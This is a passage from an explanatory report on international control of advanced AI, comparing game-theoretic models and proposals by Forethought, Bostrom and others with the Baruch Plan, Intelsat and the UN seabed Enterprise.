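Alesina and colleagues also report that a union is smaller when its members share more policies or differ more from one another. For example, a country that would gain 5 from common safety rules and lose 8 from common rules on military use would join a body that handled only safety, but not one that handled both. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economy of International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2001), finds that politics tends to produce unions that are too small and too centralised. To remedy this,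 it proposes a constitutional commitment to centralise only certain policies.

### Owners who disagree about the facts

Countries that want the same outcome may still disagree about how to achieve it, for instance because one thinks a new AI system is safe and another doesn't. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a machine that acts for several owners with different beliefs. They look for *Pareto-optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another.

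If the owners have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should give each owner's interests a fixed weight and maximise the weighted total. Critch and Russell prove that if the owners' beliefs differ, the machine must instead multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability, under that owner's beliefs, of what the machine has since observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks a new system has an 80 percent chance of passing its safety tests, while B thinks it has a 40 percent chance. From then on, A's interests count twice as much as B's if the system passes, and B's count three times as much as A's if it fails.

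Owners find this attractive because each expects to be proved right. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have to divide a cake. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half is worth 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. They could agree that Alice gets it all if it is red and Bob gets it all if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split.

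Countries that disagree about the future might therefore join a common body they would reject if the weights were fixed. Critch and Russell have this use in mind, since two nations that can't agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do may build separate ones and race.

But the gain in the cake example exists only in the owners' beliefs. Whatever the colour, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while sharing would have given them 40 in total. The loser then has a strong reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell recognise that the owners must still be willing to keep the contract after the machine has settled its implicit bets. They leave for later work the case where owners keep some control over the machine, as countries surely would.

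### Could the common body become a tyranny?

A body that controlled the world's most powerful technology might use it to rule its members, especially if its officials or strongest member took control of the body. Separate national programmes might leave several independent centres of power. Forethought lists this risk among its main hesitations about an international AGI project, because such a project would be more centralised than regulated private companies and so easier to abuse.

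This objection is strong if rivalry would preserve a balance of power, and weak if rivalry would end with one winner. Suppose B gets 20 from the common body, 6.25 from national control, and nothing if A captures the body. B should then join unless it thinks capture is more than 69 percent likely. If B would also lose 100 of what it already has when A captures the body, the limit falls to about 11 percent. But under national control, A wins the contest 75 percent of the time, and sole control might let it dominate B and impose the same loss of 100. If so, and if spending on the contest stayed the same, B should join unless capture is more than 74 percent likely.

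Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member would demand checks because it fears the others. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. The second argument works only if the median leader has real power, which is doubtful when one country holds most of the votes.

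The draft treaty has other safeguards that don't rely on good intentions. It would forbid training the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. It would also expire, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Decrypting the finished model would require the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need five others to agree.

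*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible version of the shared switch. Each of M countries regularly sends a coded message to the data centres, which keep running as long as they receive at least N. Any M − N + 1 countries can therefore stop them by withholding their messages. With nine countries, this takes six if N = 4 but only one if N = 9. By choosing N, countries decide how much risk of blackmail to accept in return for protection against capture. The host country might still find a way to remove the switches.

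National projects can also escape democratic control. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it while he was vice president.

### Three proposals for unequal countries

Countries' bargaining power over AI depends partly on how much computing power they have. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Their figures for October 2025, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, are 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. Any plan for joint control must therefore either offer the United States enough to persuade it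 to join or work without it.

Forethought would offer the United States 52 percent of the votes. It bases its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later. Major decisions, such as when to deploy an AI model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but not pass one alone, and any four other founders could also block one.

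In the bargaining model, the other founders raise the surplus by bringing money, talent and a secure supply of chips. They could also lower the American outside option by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or to build a rival project. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if American leaders come to expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, but that those leaders probably won't expect this.

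Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies in which people and governments worldwide could buy shares. This is closer to national control with a promise to share than to supranational control, since the host country would still regulate the company and could restrict exports. The promise is more believable than a bare pledge because powerful people in the host country would also own shares and lose money if their government seized the company.

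Bostrom argues that even this unequal ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A national project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96. Votes could be much more concentrated than profits. In one illustrative version, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If one share in a thousand carried 1,000 votes, the owners of those shares could outvote everyone else.

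Investors might still fear expropriation. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. The low need for labour that makes AGI so profitable would leave an AGI company with fewer defenders, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. Bostrom accepts that the chance to buy shares isn't enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own programmes, though it might make those programmes less urgent.

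Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that would exclude both leading powers, the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and resources that couldn't stay at the frontier alone. These countries must currently either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind. In the partnership, they would pool computers, data and researchers, and divide the costs and the rights to use the models. The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

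| | Forethought | Bostrom | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology | An international organisation | Shareholders around the world | A partnership of middle-sized powers |
| Who decides | Votes follow investment, with extra hurdles for major decisions | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Member states oversee managers who run the project independently |
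| Position of the United States | 52 percent of votes | Probable host and regulator | Outside |
| Main protection for weaker countries | Shared switches and a divided key to the model | Property law, and data centres in several countries | Their own frontier models |

Whether the bridge powers could keep up is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues count on five planned European sites with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, and on the kind of clever design that let the Chinese company DeepSeek approach the frontier at lower cost. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this figure includes people who have already moved to American laboratories and may not want to return. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to the planned sites, compared with $500 billion for OpenAI's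 Stargate data-centre project alone.

The partnership could be useful even if it never caught up. In the bargaining table above, if B's costs fall from three times A's to twice A's, B's share of a joint project rises from 20 to 28.3 without any contest. Forethought similarly recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. The weakness of this strategy is that the bridge powers' computers depend on American-designed chips, so the United States could worsen these powers' outside option by refusing to sell them chips.

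## How do the models compare with what states have done?

Three well-known cases resemble the choice between national and supranational control. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy, but the plan failed. Intelsat, a consortium of countries that jointly owned communications satellites, lasted for decades. The Enterprise was to mine the deep seabed on behalf of all countries, but industrial countries had most of its privileges removed before it could begin.

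### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), kept the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of every atomic activity that could endanger world security. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, partly to help it recognise cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how. A country that broke the rules, for instance by seizing one of the Authority's plants, would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

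Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed something closer to a treaty to refrain. Countries would outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in Papers Past. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

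Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have stopped partway, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

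The Soviet order had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed on a system of control. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) reports that the Soviet side itself recognised that this second agreement could not be guaranteed. American officials also worried about conventional forces. Vannevar Bush, a senior science adviser, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

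The dispute over the veto was probably less important than it seemed. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Critics such as Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann replied that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The models support the critics, because the other members' willingness to fight deters a seizure, and a voting rule does little to change that willingness. The United States had also insisted on having a veto when countries negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let others order American forces into action.

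On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Peter Kihss, *New York Herald Tribune*, excerpted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators kept talking for almost three more years, and at one point couldn't agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

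### Was the unequal start to blame?

The basic models assume identical countries, but in 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't. Extending the earlier example shows how this might have affected the American decision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader gets the whole prize of 100 a year while its monopoly lasts, and nets 25 a year from a contest once its rival catches up. A common body would give it 45 a year throughout. With a discount factor of 0.95, the leader should join if it expects its monopoly to last less than about six years.

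American estimates fell on both sides of that line. In 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years, but one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. With these payoffs, a government should have wanted a common body if it believed Bush and Conant, and refused one if it believed the war planners. The actual offer, under which the United States would give up its bombs last, suits a government that expected a long lead.

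The result depends on how much the monopoly was worth. If it was worth 60 a year instead of 100, the leader should join unless it expected to stay ahead for more than about 16 years. Wu thinks the bomb was so destructive that the United States could hardly use it to influence the shifts of power in those years, which suggests the lower figure may be more realistic.

Soviet behaviour is harder to explain this way, since a country without the bomb should have found a half share in a common body attractive. If the Soviet Union expected to catch up in three years, refusing was worth the equivalent of about 21 a year, compared with 45 from a body that worked. But the United States might have withdrawn partway through. If that would have left the Soviet Union with nothing, it should have joined only if it thought the Americans were more than about 48 percent likely to keep their word. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn,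 one of its scientific advisers, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. In the models of AI pauses, however, the incentive to race is strongest when the rivals are evenly matched. Both could be right, because equality makes it easier to agree on terms but can also make cheating more tempting.

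### Verification and distrust

Weak verification is another common explanation, but the technical problem looked manageable in 1946. A committee of scientists from the Commission's members found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was impossible. The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimated that a country would need about a year after seizing a plant to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. That is far less than the six-year delay the repeated game could tolerate with a 5 percent discount rate, though the comparison is reassuring only if other countries could still punish a country that had a few bombs.

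The Authority was also to spread its plants across many countries. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal version, this would have left a balance of facilities if the arrangement collapsed. It is an early example of letting members keep some means of restarting their own programmes.

The harder problem was getting inspectors into the Soviet Union. In August 1946, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and argued that no inspection could guarantee peace. The Soviet government had a practical reason to resist, because inspectors who found its plants would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. In the model, this danger adds to the governance loss,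 so joint control could have been a bad deal even with perfect inspection.

Soviet policy did move a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. The historian David Holloway, who describes newly available cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doesn't take this as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan helped deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly.

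Relations were also deteriorating for other reasons, including disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Distrust could explain the failure if the two countries were in an assurance game, but not if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust makes no difference.

Gromyko's recollection forty years later fits either game. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up the American one. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, or because they were keeping theirs.

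Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, the case can't show which one was decisive, but it does show that a danger has to worry the people who make the decisions. Many scientists and members of the public feared an atomic war, but Stalin apparently didn't fear the bomb or an arms race very much, and most American policymakers weren't looking more than about a decade ahead.

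### Why didn't the United States attack?

The American monopoly is also a rough test of the lock-in models, in which a patient country attacks when it has a chance to eliminate its rival for good. The United States neither used force nor threatened war to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Several American generals had favoured force, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known as a pacifist, had called for the United States to threaten war.

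Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, many officials were confident of keeping their lead, and an attack would probably have led to a general war in which Soviet forces occupied much of Europe. The United States also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. These reasons are compatible with the model of Caro-Burnett and colleagues, in which even a very patient country leaves its rival alone if eliminating it would bring large enough losses. But the case doesn't show what a country would do if it could disable its rival with few losses.

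### Intelsat

Intelsat is the best example of a common owner that worked. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), opened for signature in August 1964. Members owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. They also paid for the capacity they used and received a return on their investment.

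The models would predict cooperation here, because one country's use of a communications satellite doesn't make the satellite much less valuable to another, and may even make it more valuable, since a telephone call needs somebody at the other end. A country that seized the satellites would have gained little, because it would still have needed foreign ground stations to connect to. The game was therefore closer to harmony than to a prisoner's dilemma. Armed forces, whose needs were more sensitive, set up separate systems.

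Intelsat's terms still reflected American strength. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share of the votes at just over 60 percent. The treaty limited the combined share of later members to 17 percent, which kept the United States above half. Members were to try for unanimity, but if they failed, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone.

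Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes beyond those of the largest member, the United States. The other members had only about 40 points in total, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, but it also needed some allies. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the European members could block a decision by acting together. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra points, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could only delay them.

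The United States would have paid about $120 million of the estimated $200 million, and its partners about $80 million. Cost-sharing made an even bigger difference to small members, since a country with a 2 percent share could become part-owner of a global system for about $4 million. When bids were similar in quality, price and timing, the managers also tried to distribute contracts among members in proportion to their shares. A technology that needed little labour or capital would give countries neither of these reasons to join.

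But cost-sharing probably wasn't the main American motive. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), the American company that managed the system, had raised $200 million from investors, and it ordered the first satellite before the treaty was signed. Forethought argues that the United States wanted to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving developing countries, and that imposing a system on them would have undermined that goal. Most of the game-theoretic models leave out the benefit a country gets from appearing to share.

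### Renegotiation and privatisation

Intelsat is also a test of whether bargains follow countries' outside options. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s, but their technology wasn't good enough. They accepted American dominance in return for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected Europe to be stronger. The United States got most of the influence over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use.

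The United States kept its promise despite the commitment problem, though slowly. The interim treaty set a target of January 1970 for new arrangements, but stayed in force until they were ready in February 1973. Abbott Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". The new terms limited the American vote to 40 percent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

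It's doubtful that a country would give up as much control over a technology that could let it dominate its rivals. By 1973 the United States already had what it most wanted, the global coverage Intelsat had reached in 1969, and a smaller share of the vote didn't put American security at risk.

The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic and regional satellites, and then from fibre-optic cables. By the time it became a private company in 2001, the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the American political motive for supporting it. This history fits the idea that a common body has to earn enough to cover its fixed costs, because the spread of alternatives left Intelsat with less value to protect.

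### The Enterprise

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them, with a mining arm called the Enterprise. Companies could mine too, but each applicant had to identify enough seabed for two mines of equal value, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Companies also had to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine with loans and guarantees.

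The bargaining model predicts that countries with their own mining companies would object, because they would have to fund and equip a competitor. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. In 1994 governments negotiated a further agreement to bring in industrial countries. This agreement cancelled the duties to finance the Enterprise and transfer technology to it. The Enterprise must begin mining through joint ventures, under the same obligations as other miners. The Authority's secretariat carries out the Enterprise's functions until it can operate independently. The Authority's council has to consider allowing independent operation only when it approves another operator's mining plan or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise.

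The countries with the money and technology kept the common body but removed the terms that made it a strong competitor. This tests the assumption that members will pay for a common owner when they have good alternatives. It is a weaker test of how they would treat something very valuable, because deep-sea mining needs expensive equipment and by 1994 nobody had shown that it would be profitable.

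### Common control of AI

Governments have agreed to less on advanced AI than researchers have proposed. The Bletchley declaration and the network of safety institutes, for example, created neither a common owner nor a rule for dividing the proceeds.

Joint ownership appears in proposals, such as the treaty modelled on Intelsat and the partnership of bridge powers. Forethought describes its draft treaty as a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

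Forethought's study of Intelsat also describes how the starting position for AI differs from that for satellites. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. A government that wanted to put AI under a common body would first have to gain control of it at home. American allies also have more bargaining power than they had in 1964. The United States could build satellites without them, but its AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making chips. Forethought thinks this could make an agreement more attractive to both sides but slower to negotiate, because the allies could hold out for better terms.

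### Limits of the comparison

Three cases are too few to establish how often countries choose supranational control, and they come to mind partly because they are famous. Plans that officials dropped before any negotiation are much harder to find. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the 1920–1945 proposals for international control of aviation as the next best comparison with atomic energy, but the sample would still be very small with them included. They treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the result. That reasoning is easier to study on the American side, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

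No case meets all the assumptions of the basic model. Atomic weapons created intense rivalry, but they required enormous investment. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Satellites also needed a lot of capital, and countries had little reason to fight over them. Seabed mining was expensive, and its value was uncertain. In all three cases, some countries were far ahead of the others at the start.

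Atomic weapons are also an imperfect guide to AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, more bombs add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. They also expect AI to be harder to monitor without disrupting ordinary industry. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think these powers' interests conflict less.
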